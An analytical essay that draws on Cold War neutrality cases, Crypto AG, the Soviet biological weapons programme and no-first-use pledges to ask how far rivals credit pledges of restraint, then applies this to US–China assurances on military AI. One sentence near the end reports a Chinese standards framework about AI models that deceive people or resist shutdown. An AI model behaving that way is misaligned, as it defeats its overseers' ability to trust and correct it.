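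Two other incidents are suggestive. In 1952 a Swedish military aircraft disappeared over the Baltic while gathering intelligence, and Sweden later established that a Soviet fighter had shot it down. Espionage History Archive's *The GRU’s “Viking” Spy in NATO* (2015) claims that Wennerström had told Moscow the purpose of the flights, but it is a weak source for this. In 1981, after a Soviet submarine ran aground in southern Sweden, a forged telegram appeared in the press describing a secret agreement to let American submarines use Swedish bases in wartime. SCEEUS attributes the forgery to the Soviets and says it contained some truth. The telegram is better evidence of what Moscow wanted Swedes to believe than of what Moscow knew.

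Soviet planners could doubt Sweden's neutrality without any help from spies. The shortest routes for Western bombers to many Soviet targets crossed Sweden, whose air defences could do little about high-flying aircraft until the early 1960s. Western planners assumed that the Swedes would not try to stop the bombers. *The hidden rationality of Sweden's policy of neutrality during the Cold War* (Dalsjö, 2013) describes a dissenting school of historians who think the policy would have failed in a war, either because the Soviet Union would have attacked a Western country in its path or because Sweden's cooperation would have drawn it in on the allied side.

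In peacetime Moscow mostly put up with the arrangement. It would have preferred a Sweden without any Western ties, but could accept one that stayed out of NATO. It was right to doubt Erlander's denial, but would have been wrong to conclude that Sweden had promised to fight. The Commission thought that firm knowledge of the cooperation might have made Moscow either less willing to respect Swedish territory or more afraid of a Western response.

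Engelsberg Ideas' *The man who brought Sweden in from the cold* argues that the policy could remain credible only if the cooperation stayed hidden. That was certainly true at home. But secrecy had a disadvantage with a rival that already suspected cooperation, because Sweden could not point out how limited its preparations were without admitting they existed.

### Ukraine from 2010 to 2014

In 2010, under President Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine dropped its aim of joining NATO and adopted a law on "non-bloc" status. The law ruled out membership of military alliances, but a later parliament could repeal it. Some observers had doubts from the start. In *Ukraine’s Neutrality*, Potapkina (2010) noted that Ukraine was slow to carry out its declared policies and that its laws were often challenged.

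Yanukovych fled in February 2014 after months of protests. Russian forces then took control of Crimea, and Russia annexed it in March. Ukraine's law on non-bloc status was still in force, and parliament voted to abandon that status only in December. Opponents of neutrality often cite the annexation as proof that neutrality did not protect Ukraine. Russia Matters considers this probably their weakest argument, partly because Moscow could reasonably have assumed in early 2014 that the status would not last.

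What Russian leaders believed is uncertain because the relevant archives are closed. *Ukraine's Strategic Interactions with the EU and Russia during the Turbulent Month* reviews the competing explanations. Some scholars, including John Mearsheimer, hold that the European Union pushed into a region that Russia regarded as its own, and that Russia acted to protect its security. Others stress that the annexation was illegal and damaged European security, or examine how Russia used uncertainties in international law to justify itself. These views don't all conflict, because a government can have a real fear and still act illegally.

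By the time of the December vote, Russia had taken part of the country, which gave Ukrainians a strong new reason to want allies. The vote therefore does not prove that Moscow had been right, since a rival that acts on its disbelief can cause the outcome it feared.

Russia's annexation of Crimea fits both a real fear about Ukraine's future alignment and a wish for territory that no Ukrainian promise would have satisfied. Annexation was an odd response if Moscow mainly feared that Ukraine would join NATO, because it removed many of the voters most sympathetic to Russia and made the rest of the country more hostile. But it secured the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which a new Ukrainian government might have tried to close.

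### Crypto AG

Foreigners can also trust a claim of neutrality too much. Crypto AG, a company from the Swiss town of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries and, according to Swissinfo, did business under the guise of Swiss neutrality. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company and could read messages that its customers thought were safe. Its links with American intelligence predated this ownership. Le News' *The Swiss company that spied on the world* (2020) cites a declassified report on an agreement that William Friedman, an official of the US National Security Agency, made during a visit to the company in 1955.

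Swiss neutrality covered how the Swiss state would behave in a war. It did not cover who owned a private firm, so a foreign government that took the company's nationality as evidence of its honesty was relying on a promise Switzerland had never made.

Rivals might not have learned the truth by asking the Swiss government. A parliamentary inquiry found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned Crypto AG and had used this knowledge to decrypt foreign communications, but had not told the responsible minister, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). SecurityWeek reported that the government as a whole learned of the arrangement only in late 2019. Until then, a minister could have sincerely vouched for the company and been wrong. A government that vouches for an AI company's pledge could make the same mistake if its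 intelligence service has a private arrangement with the company.

### Why Moscow accepted Austria's neutrality

After the Second World War the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France occupied Austria. In April 1955 Austrian leaders promised in Moscow that their country would become neutral on the Swiss model. On 15 May the four powers signed a treaty restoring Austrian independence. It did not mention neutrality, because the Western powers insisted that Austria choose neutrality freely. *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*, from the Austrian Embassy in Washington, recounts that parliament passed the neutrality law on 26 October, after the occupation troops had left. Moscow therefore gave up its military hold on Austria before the law existed.

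The Soviet Union had little reason to trust Austria's promise of neutrality, because the Austrians badly wanted the occupying troops to leave. *The Austrian State Treaty and the International Decision Making Process in 1955* (2010) quotes a remark about the treaty attributed to their chancellor, Julius Raab: "I'll swallow everything." In late 1953, Soviet diplomats had warned that withdrawal would put Austria into American hands. They had some grounds for this, since Washington treated Austria as a "secret ally".

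Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?* explains the Soviet decision largely by what Moscow stood to gain. West Germany was about to join NATO, and western Austria might have followed. If Austria became neutral, NATO would have to take a long detour to move troops and supplies between Munich and Verona. The West had also made an Austrian settlement a condition for a summit that Moscow wanted. Finally, a prosperous neutral Austria might tempt other Western countries to leave NATO or stay out of it.

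*G* was large, and *L* was fairly small because Austria was too weak to be much of a threat by itself. If *G* was four times *L*, Moscow needed to be only 20 per cent sure of Austria's good faith. It credited the promise by changing its own plans, and it could do that without thinking the Austrians especially reliable. It could also see whether they kept the main parts of the bargain, since foreign bases and alliance membership are hard to hide.

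Soviet officials still doubted Austria's neutrality after the treaty. When Austria asked to buy anti-aircraft missiles, which the treaty forbade, a Soviet diplomat reportedly asked in 1965 whether the Austrians would ever shoot down an American plane. In their war games, Warsaw Pact planners assumed that NATO would enter Austria first and that the Pact would then fight there. A Hungarian exercise plan from 1965 had Soviet nuclear weapons destroying much of Vienna. Judging by the known plans, Eastern planners did not begin to assume that Austria would stay neutral until 1989.

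Soviet leaders also used disbelief as a pretext. In August 1968, when the Warsaw Pact invaded Czechoslovakia, Soviet aircraft repeatedly flew over Austria. The Soviet press then accused Austria of letting Western secret services run training centres on its soil and of smuggling soldiers and weapons into the Eastern bloc. Austria's defence minister invited the Soviet military attaché to visit Austrian military facilities, but the accusations grew worse. Mueller thinks the campaign served to warn Austria against sympathising with the Czechoslovak reformers and to shift the blame for the crisis. If the Soviets had sincerely doubted Austria's neutrality, the invitation would have been of some use to them, even though a visit could not have disproved every accusation.

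| Case | Legal basis of the claim | What the main rival gained from respecting it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1914 | Treaty that the great powers guaranteed | Little, because Germany wanted the route to France | Germany invaded |
| Norway, 1940 | Declaration under the general law of neutrality | A safe route for iron ore, as long as Britain stayed out | Germany invaded |
| Sweden, Cold War | Government policy, with no special law | A large neighbour outside NATO | Moscow tolerated it, and no war tested it |
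| Ukraine, 2010–2014 | Ordinary law | A neighbour outside NATO, as long as the law lasted | Russia annexed Crimea |
| Austria, 1955 | Constitutional law, after a bargain with Moscow | A gap between NATO forces in West Germany and Italy | Moscow withdrew, and no war tested it |

The rival's own interest explains the difference between the cases better than legal form does, since Belgium had a guarantee from the great powers and Sweden had no special law at all. In Austria, each bloc also benefited immediately because the other's army left. Austria's geography helped it only in peacetime. The Danube valley was an obvious invasion route into West Germany, so a general war might have put Austria in Belgium's position.

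### Why the famous cases mislead

These cases are not a fair sample of how rivals treat neutrality, because historians write much more about neutrals that were invaded or exposed than about those whose neighbours left them alone. Suppose rivals accept 80 out of 100 claims of neutrality and dispute the other 20, and historians study 15 of the disputed claims but only 5 of the accepted ones. Disputed claims would then make up 75 per cent of the published cases but only 20 per cent of all claims. Switzerland, Sweden, Spain and Portugal all stayed out of the Second World War, though their neighbours often respected their neutrality as much for convenience or to avoid the losses of an invasion as out of trust.

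The sample also contains too few successful deceptions, because historians can count a deception only after someone has uncovered it. For decades, the trust that Crypto AG's customers placed in the company would have looked justified. Sweden's Commission on Neutrality Policy found that officials had removed or destroyed many of the relevant military records, especially from the earlier years, and that other records had probably never been filed.

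## What happened when powers renounced weapons without inspection?

Renouncing a weapon is closer than neutrality to a pledge to stay out of a military AI race, because it is a promise about a state's own laboratories and arsenals rather than its conduct when others go to war. The most fully documented case is biological weapons, which spread disease-causing microbes or toxins. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. About two years later the Soviet leadership approved a huge secret expansion of its own programme.

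### The American renunciation

The United States backed up Nixon's announcement by destroying its stocks of agents and munitions. American and foreign journalists watched the destruction, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The army also began handing over former weapons buildings for cancer research.

In August 1972 a Soviet delegation led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured some of these buildings. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw them much as the army had left them. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. He was partly right, since a tour of a known site could not show whether the work was continuing elsewhere.

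The Americans had also concluded that biological weapons were of little military use. This made the sacrifice smaller, but it gave Moscow a different reason to believe Nixon, because a state that thinks a weapon is useless has little motive to build it in secret. It also meant that the United States did not need to trust the Soviet Union, and Nixon gave up the weapons more than two years before Moscow signed a treaty banning them.

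In 1969 Britain, which had quietly ended its own biological weapons programme, proposed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text and deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspection, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work for protective purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and a visitor may be unable to tell that work from early weapons research.

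### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to the very end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The programme violated the treaty from 1975, when it took effect, although the Soviet government had declared at ratification that it possessed no biological weapons. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven of its plants were kept ready for wartime and could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, which was civilian in name only.

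The Soviet documents on the decision remain secret, so Zilinskas reconstructs the motives from memoirs, Russian journalism and interviews with scientists who worked in the programme. Several of these motives had little to do with the United States. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West's and wanted money for genetic engineering. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the new techniques were needed for weapons. He is supposed to have said that the Committee would not support ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but several of the scientists agreed that weapons did not interest him personally.

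General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against defence ministry colleagues who thought it was ineffective and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The American renunciation may have strengthened their case, so Smirnov had a professional interest in arguing that it was a sham. Zilinskas thinks he probably told other officers that Washington had merely moved the work to private companies and universities.

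The General Staff had its own reasons. It believed the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and it worried about China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Former weapons scientists guessed that the military meant to use disease against survivors of a nuclear war, or against China's much larger population. Soviet planners also tended to copy whatever military technology they thought the Americans were developing. They had a good chance of keeping the programme secret, because the country's large civilian biotechnology industry provided cover.

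### Did Moscow disbelieve Nixon?

Zilinskas calls distrust of Nixon's order an important factor in the decision. But he believes that the heads of the KGB and the GRU, the civilian and military intelligence services, must have seen raw reports showing that the American programme had ended, though they did not necessarily pass these on. The GRU often gave the General Staff greatly exaggerated figures for American forces, which helped generals win money for new weapons.

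The KGB told scientists lower down in the Soviet program that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that their country had to do the same. All the former scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed about this had attended such briefings, and some thought them a crude appeal to patriotism. According to a University of Maryland presentation on the two men's research (2013), the KGB never offered the Biopreparat scientists any evidence.

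An honest Soviet analyst could still have found grounds for suspicion. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college ran a lead article, "Ethnic Weapons", about agents that would harm only some populations. A similar article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so the analyst could have assumed the same of the American one. Zilinskas also cites a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals wrote that the United States had long been working on genetic weapons. It shows what Soviet officers were willing to allege, but it appeared too late to have influenced a decision made in 1971.

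The Soviet leaders had a reason to expand their programme whether or not they believed Nixon. They needed to match the American programme if he was lying, and if he was telling the truth, they could be the only ones with weapons their enemies had stopped preparing for. The University of Maryland presentation describes the end of the American programme as an opportunity for unilateral advantage. It also cites the view of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, that Moscow's conduct was pure cynical deception.

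On this reading, the Soviet Union, like an army that wants to march through a neutral country, stood to lose by responding honestly even to a sincere promise. Better proof of American restraint would have weakened Smirnov's argument, but it might have strengthened the case for seeking an advantage. Disbelief was common in the programme and useful to its advocates, but it was probably not the deciding factor.

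The story of a secret American programme also outlived the people who first spread it. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, told Mikhail Gorbachev in a memorandum about the Soviet programme that the Americans had one too. When Western leaders confronted Gorbachev, he denied having such weapons and said he had heard that they did. He may have believed it, since Soviet officials had been repeating the story for 20 years.

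### The American double agents

The United States had helped to spread this story. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army passed false information on chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union, hoping to mislead its scientists. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was continuing a secret offensive biological programme. According to Leitenberg, who calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish", other government agencies did not know about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. It is unclear whether anyone then told the Soviets that the claims were false.

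One of the agents was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, brought the affair to wider notice and asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. According to a newsletter reprinted in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff told a conference in 2001 that a double-agent operation by the FBI and the army might have spurred the Soviets to make deadlier chemical and biological agents. He was referring to a different double agent, an army sergeant named Cassidy, whose false reports mainly concerned nerve gas, so the remark is weak evidence about biological weapons.

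Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme that the deception might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He reached this conclusion after interviewing former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme.

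The evidence for his conclusion is respectable but incomplete. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages, but those papers were written at least 15 years after the decision. No known account of Ovchinnikov's memorandum mentions the messages, and no informant had heard of them. But very few people knew why the leadership had approved the expansion, and an intelligence service would not normally tell scientists what its agents had reported. Soviet intelligence never found out where the supposed American programme was. That should have made it doubt the messages, though officials who expected the Americans to hide the programme could attribute the failure to concealment.

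The two conclusions are compatible. Soviet officials could have decided to expand the programme for their own reasons and then made more anthrax because they believed the Americans were making it.

Even if the deception changed nothing in Moscow, it could easily have undone the effect of an expensive and honest act. In the running example, a costly pledge raised the rival's estimate that the other state was abstaining to 79 per cent, because 27 of the 34 pledgers were abstainers and 7 were secret competitors. Suppose a spy the rival trusts then reports a secret programme, and the rival thinks such a report is five times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not. The 7 secret competitors now count as 35, so the estimate falls to 27/62, or about 44 per cent. If the pledging government's own intelligence service had kept the operation secret from it, the government would not know why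 the rival had stopped believing the pledge. The same could happen with AI if diplomats promised restraint while a military agency exaggerated its secret capabilities to frighten an enemy.

### What the West believed

The West made the opposite mistake, though few Western officials trusted the Soviet Union completely. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the protests were damaging the Biological Weapons Convention and détente, the easing of tension between the two countries.

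The Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for use in war, in what became known as the "yellow rain" affair. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet programme had not produced such toxins. The United States had therefore apparently accused Moscow wrongly, while underestimating the size of the actual Soviet programme.

Western governments doubted the Soviet promise to renounce biological weapons but planned much as if they believed it. Zilinskas judges that all NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack. Their lack of preparation mattered most in Europe, because the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. A government that thinks it would suffer little if a rival broke its pledge may be leaving its allies with most of the risk.

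The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Gorbachev and the Soviet foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. They did so privately, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Soviet foreign and defence ministers took part in discussions about concealing the programme.

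Some Soviet diplomats knew that they were passing on lies. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, brought the foreign ministry a written reply to the American and British protest. The deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, told Alibek that he knew "none of what is written here is true". The foreign ministry could do little about it, because the defence ministry and the arms industry controlled the information.

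The prospect of inspections, unlike the convention, pushed Soviet leaders towards destroying their biological weapons. In November 1986 the Politburo began discussing how to destroy the stockpile and the equipment for filling weapons, because a treaty on chemical weapons was likely to bring foreign inspectors into the country. The military then obtained repeated delays, so destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989, and advanced research continued. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, but under Vladimir Putin the Russian government again said that the work had been purely defensive.

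Much of this could happen again with military AI. Civilian work can hide military work, defensive research can look like preparation for attack, and officials who want a programme can tell their own scientists that the other side is cheating. The encouraging American example applies less well, because the United States gave up weapons it thought it could do without, whereas both Washington and Beijing regard AI as central to their military power. A biological programme also leaves more physical evidence than software does, including large fermenters, test sites and the deaths at Sverdlovsk.

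### Promises not to strike first

A nuclear no-first-use pledge is a promise never to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. It concerns a decision in a crisis, so a country that makes it can keep all its weapons. A promise that a drone will never attack without a person's approval is similar in this respect.

The Soviet Union pledged at the United Nations in June 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. NATO, which relied on the threat of using them first if Soviet tanks invaded Western Europe, declined to match the pledge. Many Western officials dismissed it as propaganda intended to undermine that threat.

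Documents made public after the Cold War gave the sceptics some support. East German military records, which West German officials studied after reunification, suggested that planning for early and heavy nuclear strikes continued into the 1980s. In 2005 Poland released a map from a 1979 exercise that showed Warsaw Pact nuclear strikes across West Germany and its neighbours. But the exercise took place before the pledge, and its scenario began with a NATO nuclear attack on Poland.

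Planners may have started with a NATO attack as a formality that let them practise a first strike without saying so, or because they expected NATO to attack. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* supports the second explanation. In the interviews and later oral histories, former officials described defensive strategic models that assumed NATO would strike first. The interviewers concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the leadership was deterred from using nuclear weapons.

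This still leaves some cases unclear. A commander convinced that the enemy is about to launch may fire first and regard it as a response. The enemy would see the strike as a broken promise, and neither side could prove what would have happened otherwise.

The pledge may also have expressed Leonid Brezhnev's wishes without controlling the army's plans. Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet general whom Zilinskas quotes, recalled that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide on using nuclear weapons. Brezhnev also left military planning to the defence ministry. A Western analyst could therefore have been right to distrust the war plans but wrong to conclude that Brezhnev was lying. He died five months after the pledge, and Russia formally dropped it in 1993.

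China has promised since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. For decades this was fairly easy to believe, because its arsenal was small and foreign analysts thought it normally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, an arrangement poorly suited to a surprise attack.

American doubts about the pledge have grown along with China's arsenal. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found fields of new missile silos in western China. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. American officials and analysts also ask whether China would keep the pledge after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, or in a war over Taiwan that it was losing.

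Chinese officials reply that their pledge not to use nuclear weapons first has no exceptions, and that China needs a nuclear force that can survive a first strike. They also point out that the United States has never made the same pledge. In 2024 China proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiate a no-first-use treaty, and it repeated its own pledge in a policy paper on arms control in November 2025. By December 2026 the five had no such treaty, and American policy still allowed first use.

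A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike and a state that wants the option of striking first both have good reason to build more silos, so China's new silos do not settle the question. China's record of keeping the promise for more than 60 years is also weaker evidence than its length suggests, because no other country has used nuclear weapons in that time either. The promise would be seriously tested only in a war that threatened China's leaders with defeat. The real test of a promise to keep humans in control of weapons would also come in wartime.

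The two promises differ in practice. Separating a warhead from a missile takes people, vehicles and storage sites, some of which may be visible to satellites, and putting them back together takes time. An armed force could remove the requirement for human approval from a weapon's software in moments, with no outward sign.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium

In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times. The United States carried out more than 20 underground tests while it lasted, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

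The Reagan administration dismissed the offer for several reasons. The Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, so a pause would barely hinder it at first. American laboratories also wanted to test new designs and check existing ones, and the administration argued that nobody could reliably detect small explosions.

Seismic stations abroad could already detect large explosions, and the lack of them was good evidence that the Soviet testing moratorium was holding. Washington could accept that Gorbachev was keeping his word and still refuse to join because it thought the United States was better off testing. In the same way, a rival can fully believe a pledge about military AI and still continue its own program because it thinks it is better off doing so.

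In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's nuclear test sites. By July an American team was recording ground movements at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, and it later had three stations in the area. The ground there was quiet and carried high-frequency vibrations well, which suggested that nearby instruments could detect much smaller explosions than distant ones.

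The project's scientists had no authority to search for hidden tests elsewhere, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing, it required them to switch off their instruments during its explosions. But they had shown that Moscow would allow American equipment close to one of its most secret sites, which many officials in Washington had thought it would never accept. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in a joint experiment, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions.

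A private group could perhaps do something similar for AI by testing a monitoring method before governments are willing to commit to it. Finding something as useful to measure would be harder. A nuclear explosion sends vibrations through hundreds of kilometres of rock that reveal its approximate size without giving away the weapon's design. A data centre's heat and power use show roughly how much computing it does, but not what the computing is for.

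## How have the United States and China received each other's assurances about military AI?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to stay out of military AI. China came closest at the A Coruña summit in February 2026, when it promised to build AI into its armed forces but refrain from an AI arms race with other countries. In Geopolitechs' translation, China says it will do this in accordance with "global trends in military transformation", its security needs and the practical requirements of its armed forces. A country that sets its pace by what other armed forces are doing comes close to racing them, so China could do much of what it promised not to do and still claim to have kept its promise.

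Beijing could hardly announce a plan to dominate military AI after making this promise and telling other countries to abandon the "obsession with absolute military advantage". Its ambassador Li Song had taken the same position at a UN weapons conference in 2021, the South China Morning Post reported. But China set no limit on how many armed drones it would build, how much they would do without human involvement, or who could buy them. It also promised to "maintain policy transparency", which it could do by publishing more policy papers.

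China's pledge to stay out of arms races predates military AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* reports that China's white papers on arms control have consistently said the country "will never engage in any form of arms race". The November 2025 white paper, published by China Daily, repeats the phrase almost exactly. China kept making the pledge while its nuclear arsenal grew, and its officials see no contradiction because they call the build-up defensive. A rival that expects the pledge whether or not China is racing has no reason to think racing is less likely when China repeats it.

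### What China would ban

In April 2018, Chinese diplomats told the UN talks in Geneva that they wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. The analyst Elsa Kania pointed out at the time that the Chinese air force had released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms that same day. The contest was consistent with the proposal because the proposed ban did not cover development.

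A Chinese position paper from the same month listed five basic characteristics of these weapons. They are lethal, they carry out the whole task without human intervention, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone with a working recall command would fall outside this definition, even if it chose its own targets. Few generals would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so China offered to give up very little. In 2022, China used the same five characteristics to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control.

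The 2018 proposal is much narrower than the promise not to race made at A Coruña, but a rival could at least say that using a weapon with all five characteristics would break it. The A Coruña promise covers the whole competition and gives a rival no comparable act to look for.

### What the Chinese armed forces ask for

Because the assurances contain so little that can be checked, American analysts have looked at what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are trying to buy. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They then themselves read a large subset on command, intelligence and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others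 were for help with choosing targets, finding American ships and submarines, countering satellites, and making and detecting deepfakes.

The PLA wrote these documents for Chinese companies, so it had a practical reason to describe what it wanted accurately. That makes them better evidence than a speech to foreign diplomats, but they are still only requests. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and none was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues had no access to secret contracts and could not tell whether any of the projects worked or entered service. Other researchers would struggle to check the study because it doesn't cite individual documents and the requests are no longer online.

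The requests don't show that China broke its promise, because they predate A Coruña, and China said openly there that it would go on modernising. Their emphasis on American ships and satellites is more relevant to whether China is racing, but China would also want to find American ships if it merely feared the US Navy. Suppose a rival thinks that 80 per cent of countries that modernise without racing would publish requests like these, and that 95 per cent of racing countries would. If the rival initially saw a 30 per cent chance that China was not racing, the requests would lower that to about 27 per cent.

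Probasco and colleagues take Beijing's statements about modernising its military entirely seriously, and conclude that it is "backing up its words with concrete steps". They advise Washington to invest in deception and in protection against Chinese sensors, to keep its limits on chip exports, and to talk to Beijing about the responsible use of software that advises commanders. They don't expect these talks to produce binding commitments.

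The same researchers also published their findings in *Foreign Affairs* in March, in an article listed as CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they discussed the requests together with the military parade of September 2025, where China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. In April, as a House committee prepared to consider new export restrictions, two of the researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, used the documents to support such limits in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

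Several requests were for systems that would gather news, social media and business data from around the world and predict political events. Probasco and colleagues warn that if Chinese leaders rely on such systems, the United States may have to rethink how it sends credible signals. An American assurance might then reach a Chinese official in a machine-generated summary, and the official might never notice the details that made it credible.

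Some Americans read China's statements more hopefully. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects them as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. MIRI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to look for a willing partner. Most of its examples are about losing control of AI in general, and a government can sincerely fear that while arming itself. The most persuasive is a September 2026 framework from China's main AI standards body, which discusses models that deceive people or resist being shut down. Its main readers are Chinese developers, so Beijing would gain little by using it to impress Washington. The framework is evidence that China worries about safety, but much weaker evidence of military restraint.

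### American assurances and the Chinese reply

American assurances have mostly been about using military AI responsibly. The main one is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Washington launched in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. It says that military AI should comply with international law, that senior officials should oversee its most consequential uses, and that armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not commit its supporters to giving up any weapon. An early version called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

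At the A Coruña summit, Washington could have repeated some of these assurances alongside other governments. The summit's document contained 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial. Only 35 of the 85 countries present had signed it by the end, and the United States and China had not. The United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024, while China had declined to.

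A refusal to sign was not necessarily stronger evidence of a country's intentions than a pledge, because countries that meant to hold back had other reasons not to sign. Fifty of the 85 countries did not sign, presumably including many with little military AI to protect, and delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and Europe had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. China's promise at the same summit not to race had evidently not reassured the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, whose country did sign. He said that Russia and China were "moving very fast" and that this made it urgent to develop AI as well as to use it responsibly.

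Jin Liang of *Beijing Daily* gave very different reasons for the two refusals. According to Geopolitechs' summary, he argued that the United States refused because it did not want rules that would slow its technology or narrow its lead. He said it wanted to write the rules with its allies, keep its options open on autonomous weapons, and present itself as a "responsible user of AI" while putting pressure on its competitors. He said China declined because the principles were vague and could lock in Western dominance.

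Yet Jin also wrote that China was catching up quickly and needed room to research, develop and deploy military AI without unreasonable limits. He had found much the same motive discreditable in Washington, and it is hard to reconcile with a promise not to race. His explanation appeared in a newspaper and may not match the reasoning of the officials who made the decision. It does show how perceived alignment can work in practice, since people can regard an act as prudent when their own country does it and still see it as ambition in a rival.

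China's defence ministry has been blunter about American policy. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic and soon after American strikes on Iran, its spokesman Jiang Bin objected to the unrestricted military use of AI and to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026) reported his warning that the world of the film *The Terminator* could come true. Jiang was judging the United States by what it demands of its suppliers, much as American analysts judge the PLA by what it requests from its own. This evidence doesn't show how either country's systems behave once soldiers are using them.

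### What the joint statements say

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement covers only that decision, so software could still judge whether a missile warning was real, or recommend targets to a leader who had minutes to choose. American policy was already broader, because the United States had promised in a 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision.

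This commitment is fairly easy to believe, because most leaders would want to keep such a decision in their own hands whatever their rival did. The main exception would be a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Perimeter, to make sure it could retaliate even then.

In May 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks would be the first of their kind under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). But when Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*,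 she found that they meant different things by "stability", which she called "a mutually useful ambiguity".

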